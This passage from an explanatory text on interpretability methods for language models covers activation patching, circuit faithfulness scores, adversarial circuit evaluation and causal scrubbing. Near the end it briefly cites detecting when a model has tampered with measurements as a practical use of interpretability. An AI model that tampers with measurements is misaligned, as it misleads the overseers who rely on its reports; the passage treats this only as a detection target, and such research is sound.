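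and reaches the full 5. But the misleading direction leaves exactly the same remainder, so it passes too. A network with one output has only one direction left once everything disconnected is gone. The small example shows how the problem can arise, but it can't show whether the test tells good directions from bad ones.

The argument over GPT-2 is partly about how to measure success. Wu and colleagues note that the MLP patch made the model choose the wrong name only 4.2% of the time, and they regard this as a failure to find anything. Their own studies often reach much higher rates, such as 85%. They add that a percentage drop in logit difference can exaggerate tiny changes. For example, a fall in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a drop of about 50%. But GPT-2's average logit difference here was about 3.5, which is far from a tie, so a 46.7% drop is roughly 1.6. Makelov and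 colleagues point out that three parts of the model with such an effect would change the answer.

The reply is stronger on another experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues found directions that made GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model, swap one fact for another. They trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. As Wu and colleagues object, such a direction may do no more than produce the desired answer, and probably would not work for other facts.

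Wu and colleagues repeated the name-position experiment and got nearly the same results. Like Makelov and colleagues, they concluded that the MLP carries hardly any of this information. They also accept that directions of this kind will be common, but call them a fact about the network's geometry rather than an illusion. Whether these directions are misleading depends on the claim being made. Patching this direction does change the output, but neither group's results support the claim that GPT-2 uses this MLP to pass on the position of the name. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the MLP could instead contain two real signals that normally cancel, but find it implausible that this would happen in every layer where such directions exist.

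Grant and colleagues similarly argue that a patch that moves activations outside their natural range may be harmless for one claim and "pernicious" for another, for instance if it activates a hidden pathway and the claim is about the normal one. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) is meant to flag such cases automatically. It marks a patch as pernicious if the activation is far from the normal range and the effect is at least a tenth of the original difference between the runs. This is only a rule of thumb, since a large effect could also come from the pathway the model normally uses. Researchers have lacked cases with known answers for checking such detectors, and *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) aims to provide them.

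### How much the prompts and the metric matter

Even when researchers patch whole heads, they have to decide how to corrupt the prompt and how to score the result. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared two ways to corrupt the prompt. One adds random noise to the model's representation of the key words, and the other replaces those words with similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum".

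Earlier research corrupted prompts with noise and argued from the results that GPT-2 XL recalls facts mainly in its early-middle MLP layers. Zhang and Nanda found the same clear peak around layer 16 when they used noise, but hardly any peak when they swapped words instead. Across their settings, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. The location of a fact looks much less definite if it depends on the method of corruption, though these results do not show which finding is right.

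Noise also seems to disrupt the name-completion mechanism. On clean sentences, the name movers put more than half of their attention on the right name. After a swap, they behaved normally, with the two names' roles reversed. After noise, they split their attention between the names, with 0.26 on one and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered all of the logit difference after a swap but only about half after noise.

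The choice of word to corrupt also had a large effect, since each choice traces different information through the network. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John", patching found at most one of the three name movers, but most of their methods found all three when they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead.

Measuring a patch's effect by the probability of the right answer can miss a component that works against that answer. In the corrupted run, the model gave the original right name an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. One of the negative name movers lowered it by 0.022, too little to meet Zhang and Nanda's threshold for detection. They detected the same head when they used the logit difference, which has no such floor. They therefore recommend corrupting prompts by swapping words and measuring effects with logit differences.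 Heimersheim and Nanda also prefer logit differences but suggest calculating several metrics, since this takes little extra work and agreement between them is stronger evidence.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, recommends combining patching with ablation, prompts not used in the analysis, and control patches of unrelated activations. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a study of a vision model, points out that papers often leave the replacement value, the metric and the reference data implicit, although readers need all three to interpret an effect.

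### From an effect to a label

If ablating or patching a component has a large, repeatable effect, the component makes a difference to the behavior under that intervention and on the prompts tested. The effect gives much less support to researchers' description of what the component does, as the "Donkey Kong transistors" example showed.

The name movers could also be given two labels, "copies names" or "copies whatever word it attends to". In name-completion sentences these heads attend mostly to names, so both labels predict the same loss when someone ablates the heads, whether with zeros, averages or activations from another sentence. More ablations on the same sentences would make the effect more certain without favoring either label. To distinguish the labels, a researcher could force the heads to attend to "store" and check whether the model's score for "store" goes up.

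## Scoring a whole circuit

To test a whole circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and check whether what is left still produces the behavior. Wang and colleagues tested the name-completion circuit this way, though they left the MLPs running as usual. They kept each of the circuit's 26 heads only at the positions in the sentence where it has a role in their explanation, or 1.1% of all head-position pairs. Everywhere else, they replaced a head's output with its average over sentences that have the same template but three unrelated names. These averages preserve the grammar of the sentence but not the information about which name appears twice.

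### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let $M$ be the model, $C$ the circuit, and $F$ the average logit difference that remains after such an ablation. For the whole model, $F(M)$ is 3.56. Wang and colleagues set three criteria:

- **Faithfulness.** The circuit alone should do the task about as well as the model, so $|F(M) - F(C)|$ should be small.
- **Completeness.** The circuit should contain everything the model uses for the task. If it does, the circuit and the model should respond alike when researchers remove the same parts from both. For every set $K$ of parts in the circuit, $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ should be small.
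- **Minimality.** Every part should earn its place. For each part $v$, there should be some set $K$ of other parts such that removing $v$ as well as $K$ makes a real difference, so that $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is large.

The set $K$ is needed because of redundancy, as in the OR circuit. If either of two mechanisms is enough for the task, a circuit with only one of them is perfectly faithful. But it is incomplete, because if researchers remove that mechanism from both the circuit and the model, the circuit has nothing left while the model still works. In a circuit with both mechanisms, removing part of one may affect performance only once the other is gone.

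The name-completion circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference, falling short by 0.46. It also met the minimality criterion, though that criterion was lenient. Wang and colleagues found a set $K$ for every head that showed the head had an effect, but for some heads the effect was only about 1% of the model's logit difference.

Completeness is harder to test, because even 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. When Wang and colleagues removed random sets and whole classes of heads, the circuit and the model responded similarly. A greedy search then built sets one head at a time to make the gap between the circuit and the model as large as possible. It found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the difference between the intact model and one with no preference between the names. So the model must do some of the task in ways that the circuit leaves out. The sets mixed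 heads from several classes and had no obvious meaning, so it was hard to tell from them what was missing.

Wang and colleagues also scored a simpler circuit without the backup and negative name movers. Its logit difference was within about 0.1 of the model's, at least as close as the full circuit's, so faithfulness alone gave no reason to add the other heads. Removing whole classes of heads showed that the simpler circuit was less complete, but both circuits did about equally badly against the greedy search.

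### How the experiment changes the score

The 87% figure depends on both the circuit and the test. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that each differed from all the others in at least one respect. They then rescored the name-completion circuit in several ways, again as a percentage of the model's logit difference. A score above 100% means that the circuit's logit difference in favor of the right name is larger than the model's, and a score below 0% means that the circuit gives the wrong name the higher logit.

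| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections between parts instead of whole heads | Much higher, with a median well over 100% |
| Use activations from another sentence instead of averages | Lower, though not significantly so when ablating connections |
| Ignore the positions at which each head should act | Lower |
| Compute the averages from more sentences | Higher |
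| Test only sentences that mention the repeated name first | Higher |
| Compute a percentage for each sentence, then average | Much higher |

The first result troubled Miller and colleagues most. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections, so ablating all other connections is the closest test of their claim. If they had seen a score well over 100%, they might have trusted the circuit less or chosen different parts.

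The last row concerns whether to average before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the model's, and both are reasonable. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one sentence and 0.1 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 0.3. Averaging the logit differences first gives 1.65 out of 2.05, or about 80%. Averaging the two percentages, 75% and 300%, gives about 188%.

Other circuits' scores also depended on what replaced the activations outside the circuit. One circuit in Pythia-2.8B helps recall whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When Miller and colleagues replaced the activations outside it with ones from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, the circuit never gave the right answer. It did far better when they used average activations instead. However, the researchers who found this circuit were trying to locate where the model recalls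 the fact, and had not claimed to find the full mechanism.

These choices also affect what the circuit has to do. The compiled transformer that computes the fraction of "x" tokens has a connection that carries only the positions of the tokens. Positions are the same for every input of the same length, so resampling preserves this information and the circuit doesn't need the connection. Zero ablation removes the information, so the circuit needs the connection. An earlier comparison of three automatic search methods had counted this connection as part of the correct circuit, even though the methods relied on resampling. When Miller and colleagues used the correct circuit for the type of ablation, and had every method rate connections, all three recovered it perfectly. For name completion, similarly, they recommend zero ablation for including the mechanism that decides a name should come next,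 and mean ablation for taking that decision as given.

Researchers also use these scores to choose between circuits. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits that automatic methods had found for four language-model tasks. Its faithfulness score measured how close a circuit's next-token probabilities were to the model's. The study also checked, on separate prompts, how often each circuit gave the same answer as the model (or, for one task, an acceptable answer). The circuit with the better faithfulness score did worse on this check in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method.

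The loss was usually small under resampling, averaging about one or two percentage points, but it could be much larger with zero ablation. Among altered versions of a published circuit for comparing years, the worse circuit scored better in 53.4% of pairs, with an average loss of 25.5 points.

Geng and colleagues blame the ablation itself, because the parts in a circuit normally receive signals from the parts outside it and may work differently without them. They took 100 pairs that the score had ranked wrongly and restored some of the model's normal signals. This corrected the ranking in 96 cases, although the search could try up to 50 combinations of signals per case. Both of their measures test the circuit with the rest of the model ablated, so a better score on answers does not show that a circuit matches the model's mechanism. Because of this sensitivity to ablation, the software toolkit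 *CircuitKIT* (2026) reports results for several kinds of ablation and offers six kinds of check.

### Comparison with random circuits

A score of 87% is hard to interpret without knowing how other circuits would score. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual criteria into statistical tests. Each test starts from a null hypothesis, which the researchers reject only if the data contradict it strongly enough. They applied the tests to two compiled circuits and four that researchers had found in trained transformers, for completing names, comparing years, continuing a repeated sequence (induction), and completing the documentation of a Python function (docstring).

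| Test | Null hypothesis | A circuit passes if they | Circuits that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outperforms the model on 40% to 60% of inputs | keep it | Compiled only |
| Independence | Without the circuit, the model's performance on an input is unrelated to the intact model's | keep it | Compiled, induction |
| Minimality | Removing a connection has more effect than removing an irrelevant one over 90% of the time | keep it for every connection | Compiled, induction, docstring |
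| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than a random one less than 90% of the time | reject it | All four found circuits, though not against random circuits of every size |
| Partial necessity | Ablating the circuit does more damage than ablating a random one at most 90% of the time | reject it | All four, or three against a harder comparison |

To make a random circuit, Shi and colleagues traced random paths from the model's input to its output until they had enough connections. They drew 100 such circuits for each comparison. For the minimality test, they added one random path to the published circuit, removed one of the new connections, and measured the change. They assumed that the new connections were irrelevant, so removing a genuine part of the circuit should cause a larger change.

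The name-completion circuit failed all three strict tests, but it was significantly more faithful than random circuits, even those with 90% of the model's connections. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a random circuit of that size will often lack at least one connection the task needs. Shi and colleagues expect a random circuit to match the published one only when it happens to contain the entire published circuit. The result does rule out the possibility that the published circuit is no better than one chosen at random.

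The damage from ablating a circuit was a poor measure of its quality. For name completion and comparing years, ablating the circuit did more damage than ablating the entire model when the ablated activations were replaced with ones from altered prompts, but not when they were replaced with zeros. The docstring circuit failed the harder comparison in the table, which drew random circuits from the whole model instead of only from the parts outside the published circuit.

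Comparing a circuit with another task's circuit can be a more demanding test than comparing it with a random one. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) found, across six tasks and five models, that ablating a task's own circuit of heads and MLPs reduced accuracy about as much as ablating a different task's circuit. A large drop may therefore mean that the circuit contains parts the model needs for almost everything. Circuits of individual neurons were more specific to their tasks, but varied more within each task.

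Shi and colleagues also removed connections from the published circuits one by one, starting with those that mattered least. The name-completion circuit could lose about 20% of its connections with little effect on faithfulness, and the circuit for comparing years about 50%. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding that every head contributes something, because they tested heads rather than connections and could first remove other heads that did the same job. Shi and colleagues left the rest of the circuit in place when they tested a connection, so one that serves only as a backup would look unnecessary.

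Passing the equivalence or independence test is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because a circuit passes when the test detects no difference. A bad circuit could pass if there are too few prompts, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests would miss a real difference.

### Inputs on which the circuit fails

A circuit that recovers 150% of the model's logit difference on half the sentences and 24% on the other half averages 87%, even though it doesn't match the model on any of them. The name-completion circuit has some of this problem. Miller and colleagues found that the middle half of its scores on individual sentences could span about 50 percentage points, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent.

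In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the cases where a circuit matches the full model worst. For each task, they paired each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 others that supplied the replacement activations, which gave a million pairs. For each pair, they measured the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities and the circuit's, which is zero if the probabilities are identical and larger the more they differ.

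| Circuit | Average divergence | Largest divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Name completion | 5.15 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 12.07 |
| Comparing years | 2.09 | 5.31 |

The worst prompt for name completion was "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The model strongly favored "Tiffany", while the circuit's top three answers were "them", "the" and "Daniel". The name "Daniel" came from the sentence that supplied the replacement activations.

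This test was harsher than the original because the replacement sentence could mention a different object and place. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso argue that this is fair because nothing in the three-step explanation depends on the object or the place. When they kept both the same, the average divergence for name completion fell to 0.59, but the worst case was still more than 15 standard deviations above the average. In such cases, the circuit confidently repeated the subject's name or gave a name from the replacement sentence.

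They noticed that many of the worst prompts involved a kiss or a necklace, and suggested that parts outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. They report further evidence for the pattern, but the ten worst pairs are weak support for it, because they contain only six different prompts, three of which involve a basketball. The suggested mechanism is also a guess made after seeing the failures, so it needs its own test.

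The circuit for comparing years did better. Its task is to complete sentences such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year, and even in the ten worst cases its top answer was the same as the model's. Someone could have predicted that such cases would be the worst, because the prompt had a late year, which allows few answers, while the replacement activations came from a prompt with a very early year, which allows almost any.

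Sampling can show how common bad cases are, but it can't establish how bad the worst one is. With 1,282 independent samples, for example, a researcher can be 95% confident that the sample's 96th percentile is at least as high as the true 95th percentile. The remaining 5% of inputs could be arbitrarily worse.

### New prompt formats

All these tests used the same kinds of sentence that researchers had used to find the circuits. Wang and colleagues had shown that GPT-2 small makes many more mistakes when "Mary" also appears twice. A faithful circuit should make those mistakes too, but *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that the circuit does significantly better than the model on these prompts.

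The ablation causes this. In the full model, one of the S-inhibition heads divides its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John". In the circuit, the ablation has removed the information from every position this head could read except the second "John", so the head attends mostly there. The circuit then suppresses "John" and gives the right answer. It avoids the model's mistakes because the ablation has already determined which name to suppress. Nobody could have noticed this on the original sentences, because only one name appeared twice.

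Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested new formats more broadly. They wrote several versions of four tasks. For name completion, these included sentences with three people, passive sentences, and sentences about "Person X" and "Person Y". They used an automatic method to find a circuit for each version, then tested it on another version of the same task. A circuit failed if it scored lower than the circuit found on that other version and the gap was too large to be explained by chance variation in the test prompts.

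In only 43 of 136 pairs did each circuit work on the other's prompts. In 86 pairs only one did, and in 7 neither did. For name completion in GPT-2 small, none of the seven pairs worked in both directions. GPT-2 was right only 61% of the time on prompts with three people and 68% on prompts with an extra sentence in the middle, so some of these circuits describe a behavior that the model performs unreliably. But larger models had the same problem on tasks they did well. One task listed eight objects in boxes and asked what a particular box contained. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object recovered 93% of the model's logit difference on those questions, but only 27% on questions about the eighth.

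A one-way failure may just mean that one version needs everything the other does, plus more. Failure in both directions is better evidence that the model uses different mechanisms, but it was rare. Li and Subramani found that circuits of whole heads and MLPs were highly consistent within most tasks. Rai and colleagues compared circuits made of connections, which are more detailed, so two circuits could contain the same heads but work differently.

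Rai and colleagues also showed that a circuit can score well by combining separate mechanisms. They gave the search method a mixture of name-completion prompts and repeated lists of names that GPT-2 had to continue. The resulting circuit recovered 63% of the logit difference on each task, about the same as circuits found on either task alone. But the circuit found only on the lists scored −47% on name completion, worse than having no circuit at all. Of the mixed circuit's connections, 39% were shared only with the name-completion circuit and 32% only with the list circuit. This did not happen with every pair of tasks and search method.

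### Different explanations with the same score

Calculating $F(C)$ requires knowing which parts are in the circuit, but not what anyone thinks they do. If someone swapped the labels "name mover" and "S-inhibition head" in the diagram, the explanation would be wrong, but the circuit would still score 87%, and its completeness and minimality scores would stay the same.

A more realistic example is the second step of the explanation, "suppress the repeated name". The S-inhibition heads might reduce the name movers' attention to the name "John", or to whichever name is in a certain position. Both accounts fit the phrase and involve the same heads, so no circuit score can distinguish them.

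Wang and colleagues used activation patching to separate the effect of the repeated name from the effect of its position. They replaced the output of the S-inhibition heads with the output those heads produced on altered sentences, in which the repeated name, its position, or both were different.

| Information about the name | Position unchanged | Position reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3.55 | −0.99 |
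| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The numbers are average logit differences. Reversing the position made the model prefer the wrong name even when the information about the name was still correct, which we would not expect if the heads mainly passed on the name. Reversing the name alone only halved the logit difference, so both signals matter, but position matters more. The position also seems to be relative, because the logit difference hardly changed when Wang and colleagues used sentences with longer openings but kept the two mentions of "John" the same distance apart.

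Miller and colleagues point out that causal scrubbing, unlike the usual circuit scores, requires researchers to specify what each part does.

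## Causal scrubbing and causal abstraction

Causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests whether each part of a model represents what an explanation claims it does. If a part represents the same thing on two inputs, swapping its activations between them should not change the model's behavior. Some swaps that should have no effect will change the behavior if the explanation is wrong about what the part represents.

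For example, somemight claim that the S-inhibition heads pass on only the position of the repeated name. If so, the model should work equally well when their output is replaced with their output on any other sentence that has the repeated name in that position, even if the name is different. When Wang and colleagues made this replacement by hand, the logit difference fell by about a third, so the claim is only partly right. Causal scrubbing makes such replacements throughout the model at once and reduces the result to one number. In an early draft, *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues note that ordinary ablations suit claims about which components matter, but not claims about the information each component processes.

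### Two graphs and a mapping

To use the method, a researcher has to write the explanation as a hypothesis with three components:

- **The model graph, $G$.** Each node computes something from the nodes that feed into it. Researchers may redraw the graph, for instance by splitting a layer's output into a sum over its heads, as long as the outputs stay the same on every input in the data.
- **The interpretation graph, $I$.** Its nodes compute things a person can understand, such as whether a number is above 3.
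- **The mapping, $c$.** It matches each node of $I$ to its own node of $G$. Where one node feeds another in $I$, the matching nodes in $G$ must be connected in the same way.

Any node of $G$ without a counterpart in $I$ is unimportant under the hypothesis. The test requires only that activations with the same meaning be interchangeable, and the mapping does not specify how an activation encodes its meaning.

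Redwood Research illustrates this with a model that receives three numbers. According to the hypothesis, node A computes whether the first number is above 3, node B computes whether the second is, and node D combines the two answers with OR. The third number and a further node, C, are unimportant. Here is what the hypothesis implies for the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4):

| Node | On (5, 6, 7) | On (8, 0, 4) | Exchange allowed? |
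|---|---|---|---|
| A: first number above 3 | true | true | Yes |
| B: second number above 3 | true | false | No |
| D: at least one above 3 | true | true | Yes |
| C: no role | – | – | Yes, with any input |

If A really checks whether the first number is above 6, the activations for 5 and 8 have different meanings. Exchanging them would change the model's answer on an input such as (5, 0, 7), where the second number can't make up for the first.

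### The algorithm

The algorithm works backward from the output:

1. Draw a reference input at random. The scrubbed model has to give the right answer for this input.
2. For each node that feeds into the current one and has a role in the hypothesis, draw a random input on which that node has the same meaning as on the reference. The new input becomes that node's own reference.
3. For the feeding nodes without a role, take the activations from any random input.
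4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 further back until reaching the model's inputs, then compute forward from the collected values.
5. Do all this many times and average the model's performance.

Suppose the reference is (5, 6, 7). D is true on it, so the algorithm might draw (8, 0, 4) as D's own reference. It must then pick an input for A whose first number is above 3, perhaps (9, 1, 2), and an input for B whose second number is not above 3, perhaps (1, 2, 6). For C, it can use any input. Inside A, the second and third numbers are also unimportant, so the algorithm replaces the 1 and the 2 with numbers from another input. The model ends up running on pieces of several inputs, none of which is (5, 6, 7). If the hypothesis is right, the model should still output "true".

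When a node affects the output along several paths, each path gets its own copy of the node with its own random inputs. This makes the test thorough but slow, because in the worst case computation grows exponentially with the size of the interpretation graph.

Redwood Research scores the result by the model's loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce. It is close to zero when the model gives the right answer a high probability, and large when the model is confidently wrong. The score is

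$$\text{performance recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{model}}} \times 100\%$$

where $L_{\text{model}}$ is the ordinary loss, $L_{\text{scrubbed}}$ is the loss after all the swaps, and $L_{\text{baseline}}$ is the loss when nothing relevant is left. Scores below 0% and above 100% are possible.

### A model that checks parentheses

The researchers first tried the method on a small transformer that judges whether a string of parentheses is balanced, like "(())", or not, like "())(". From earlier work they already had an explanation, which they now wrote as three claims:

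1. Three late heads pass the important information to the output. Two of them check that the string starts with "(" and contains equal numbers of "(" and ")". The third checks that the nesting depth never becomes negative.
2. The two counting heads use only the first position, where an earlier head has written the share of parentheses that are open.
3. The depth head uses every position, and what matters at each is whether the depth, counted from the right, is negative there.

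| Claims | Performance recovered |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 88% |
| 1 and 3 | 84% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 72% |

The score fell as the claims became more specific, because a more specific hypothesis permits more swaps and so has more chances to fail. The last test combined activations from up to 51 different strings in a single run. Redwood Research concluded that the claims were reasonably but not completely accurate.

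These percentages are easy to overinterpret. For the 0% baseline, the researchers shuffled the correct answers, which gave the model a loss of 4.30 because it was almost always right and very confident. About 26% of the strings were balanced, so a program that ignored the string and always put the chance of balance at 26% would have a loss of about 0.57 and so "recover" 87%. With all three claims, the scrubbed model's loss was 1.22, worse than this program's.

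The comparison is a little unfair because the scrubbed model stays confident when the swaps lead it to a wrong answer, so a modest number of errors raises its loss a lot. Its accuracy is easier to interpret. It was right 82% of the time, while always answering "unbalanced" would be right 74% of the time. The explanation clearly captures something, but the 72% figure doesn't mean that it covers 72% of the mechanism.

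### Induction heads

An induction head helps a model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Suppose a story mentions "Mr. Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs. Durs". The model splits the name into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", so the next token should be "ley". The usual account has two steps:

1. At the first "ley", a previous token head in an early layer records that the token before it was "urs".
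2. At the second "urs", an induction head in a later layer looks for a position whose previous token was "urs". It finds "ley" and copies it to the output.

To turn this into a hypothesis, the researchers had to specify where the induction head's query, keys and values come from. A head compares a query at the current position with a key at each available position to determine where to attend. It then copies a value from the positions it attends to. On the simple account, the query and the value come only from the tokens, while the key comes only from the previous token head.

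A companion post, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, tests this account in a two-layer, attention-only language model with eight heads per layer. The researchers identified two induction heads from their attention patterns. They measured the loss on web text, at tokens after which induction is often helpful. Replacing the two heads' outputs with their outputs on another text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. This replacement is the 0% baseline here, so the scores measure only the induction heads' contribution.

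| Account of the induction heads | Query | Key | Value | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Add the average attention of first-layer heads to the current and previous tokens | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Let queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also run four first-layer heads without any swaps | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
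| Instead, treat three of those heads as always attending to the current token when forming queries | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The simple account recovered 35%. Its biggest mistake concerned the query, which depends on more than the current token. First-layer heads usually put some of their attention on the current token, which changes that token's representation in a predictable way. The researchers suspected that the induction heads had learned to rely on this change. They also suspected that an induction head responds more strongly when several tokens match, such as both "D" and "urs". Adding both ideas to the account raised the score to 76%.

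Three first-layer heads often attended to earlier copies of the current token. When the researchers ran these heads and the previous token head normally, the score reached 91%, but the account then included hardly any claim about what the four heads do. A first-layer head receives only the tokens themselves, so attending to an earlier copy of "urs" gives it the same information as attending to the current "urs". The last revision, which is more specific, therefore treated the three heads as if they always attended to the current token, and it recovered 86%.

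The researchers preferred the more specific account despite its lower score. An extremely vague hypothesis can score 100% without explaining anything. If it claims that every part carries all the information about the input, then no two different inputs count as equivalent, so the algorithm makes no swaps.

Some of the people who had originally described induction heads guessed the simple account's score roughly right when the researchers asked them. A reader who knew only the two-step account would probably have guessed much higher. The 86% figure calls for some caution because the researchers revised the account four times in response to its scores. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms, the figure measures accuracy more than fruitfulness.

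Later work on another model supports part of the revised account, the finding that queries and keys depend on several tokens. Saanum (2025), in *Not induction heads created equal*, examined five induction heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B on texts where a token was followed by different tokens in different places. The heads generally used the preceding context to attend to the right continuation and ignore the wrong ones.

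There is also good evidence that induction heads matter, even if the simple account of them is incomplete. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova ablated a small share of these heads in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. Performance on abstract pattern recognition fell by up to about 32%, to nearly the level of random guessing. The term "induction head" may also cover more than one mechanism. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* distinguishes heads that copy single tokens from heads that seem to carry the representation of a whole word.

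### False explanations with high scores

If two features always occur together in the data, they permit the same swaps, so causal scrubbing can't show which of them a part represents. A strong but imperfect correlation can also hide a mistake. In an early version of the parentheses explanation, the counting heads checked only for equal numbers of "(" and ")". This version recovered 88%, which did not reveal that anything was missing. When the researchers added the check that the string starts with "(", the score rose to 93%.

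The data also limit which swaps are possible. Redwood Research gives the example of a hypothesis about texts with a certain first name at positions 12, 45 and 317 and a certain surname at three other positions. The dataset may contain only one such text, which leaves the algorithm nothing to swap in. Continuous features cause a similar problem because the algorithm requires exact agreement. It won't exchange an activation that represents 0.731 for one that represents 0.732, even if the model treats them alike.

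Omitting a component that works against the right answer can inflate an explanation's score. If an explanation of name completion omits the negative name movers, causal scrubbing replaces their activations with ones from other sentences. They then lower the scores of unrelated names instead of the correct one, so the scrubbed model favors "Mary" more than it should. This gain can hide the damage from other omissions.

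Swapping parts independently can also remove noise that hurts the real model. Suppose the output contains an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and a researcher redraws the graph so that two nodes each contribute half of it. In the real model, the two halves are always equal. If the algorithm draws them from separate inputs, the variance becomes

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{4} + \frac{\sigma^2}{4} = \frac{\sigma^2}{2}$$

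and the scrubbed model looks better for no good reason. The researchers saw an unjustified gain of this sort with the parentheses checker. One version of the explanation went from 77% to 84% when they made it more specific, although the additional swaps should have made the test harder.

They also devised an extreme case, in which a model is asked for one bit of a scrambled number. In easy mode, a right answer scores 2 points and a wrong one scores −1. In hard mode, the scores are 10 and −20. "I don't know" always scores 0. The model cannot unscramble numbers, so it guesses in easy mode and answers "I don't know" in hard mode. If the modes are equally common, it averages 0.25 points per question.

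One false explanation is that the model can determine the right answer in hard mode. For a hard-mode number whose answer is 1, the algorithm may swap in any input on which the explanation gives the output 1. Half the time, this is another hard-mode number, and the model answers "I don't know". The other half, it is an easy-mode number on which the model happened to guess 1, which earns 10 points. The hard-mode average becomes 5, and the overall average rises to about 2.6. The algorithm used the right answer to choose the swap, so the scrubbed model appears to have information that the real model lacks.

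Redwood Research proposes an adversarial test to catch such explanations. An adversary adds details to a proposed hypothesis, looking for the additions that change the scrubbed performance most. For instance, the adversary could add the negative name movers, and the change in score would show that the hypothesis had left out something important. An explanation would pass only if no addition made much difference. However, the researchers had not worked out how to combine two hypotheses that divide the model into incompatible parts. They see an explanation as an argument that a later argument may overturn, and they don't expect any test to reject every false explanation.

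### Disagreement over what the results meant

Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of the method, later reviewed it in the comments on the post. Shlegeris still considered the score the most reasonable measure of how much of a behavior someone had explained, but thought the project's main contribution was showing how poor the explanations were. Induction heads had turned out not to be the simple circuit that many people described, and scrubbing the name-completion explanation had given "mediocre results". Redwood Research gave up interpretability research a few months after the project, and Shlegeris was glad it did.

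Shlegeris believes that nobody has produced a very faithful explanation of a model beyond toy size, or is likely to. If so, refining measures of faithfulness further would make little sense. Shlegeris recommends judging methods that use a model's internals by how much they help with a practical task, such as detecting when a model has tampered with measurements. Shlegeris also suggests that few researchers adopted causal scrubbing because it is annoying to implement and makes their explanations look bad.

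Another commenter replied that people had used the method on small models with decent success. The commenter had written a version of the test and found that a published explanation of how a toy model does modular arithmetic (arithmetic on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2) held up quite well. Two other researchers had used similar tests to confirm their solutions to a set of interpretability puzzles. The commenter agreed that explanations usually do poorly on the test and that this is partly why the method hasn't been widely adopted.

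These successes are consistent with Shlegeris's pessimism, which concerns larger models. They also show that the method can produce favorable results, so low scores elsewhere don't simply reflect an impossible standard. Another commenter had worried that the bar was too high for real circuits.

In a separate comment, one of the researchers regretted having thought they knew how to interpret the scores. A score like 95% would have suggested that an explanation was basically correct. With the lower scores they got, they couldn't tell whether an explanation was mostly right but missing a few minor factors, or too incomplete to be useful. The researcher proposed using the score to search for explanations, then judging the explanations by whether they help with another task, such as constructing inputs that make the model fail.

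Practical usefulness can't fully replace faithfulness, since even the false highlights in Jacovi and Goldberg's example helped users. Using an explanation to make the model fail is a more informative test than checking whether users make better decisions, because it works reliably only if the explanation is right about something in the model.

### Interchange interventions

Another group developed a similar approach, largely independently, from theories about when one causal model simplifies another. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) present it as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability. They describe the field's purpose as finding algorithms that are "faithful simplifications" of a network. They also use the approach to describe many other methods in common terms, including activation patching, circuit analysis, sparse autoencoders and causal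 scrubbing.

The main experiment is the interchange intervention:

1. Choose a base input and a source input, and run both the network and the proposed algorithm on each.
2. In the network's base run, replace one part's activation with the activation from the source run.
3. In the algorithm's base run, replace the matching variable with its value from the source run.
4. Check whether the network and the algorithm now give the same output.

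Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such experiments in which the outputs agree. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes it as a graded measure of faithfulness. Gupta and colleagues trained their InterpBench models to pass a test of this kind.

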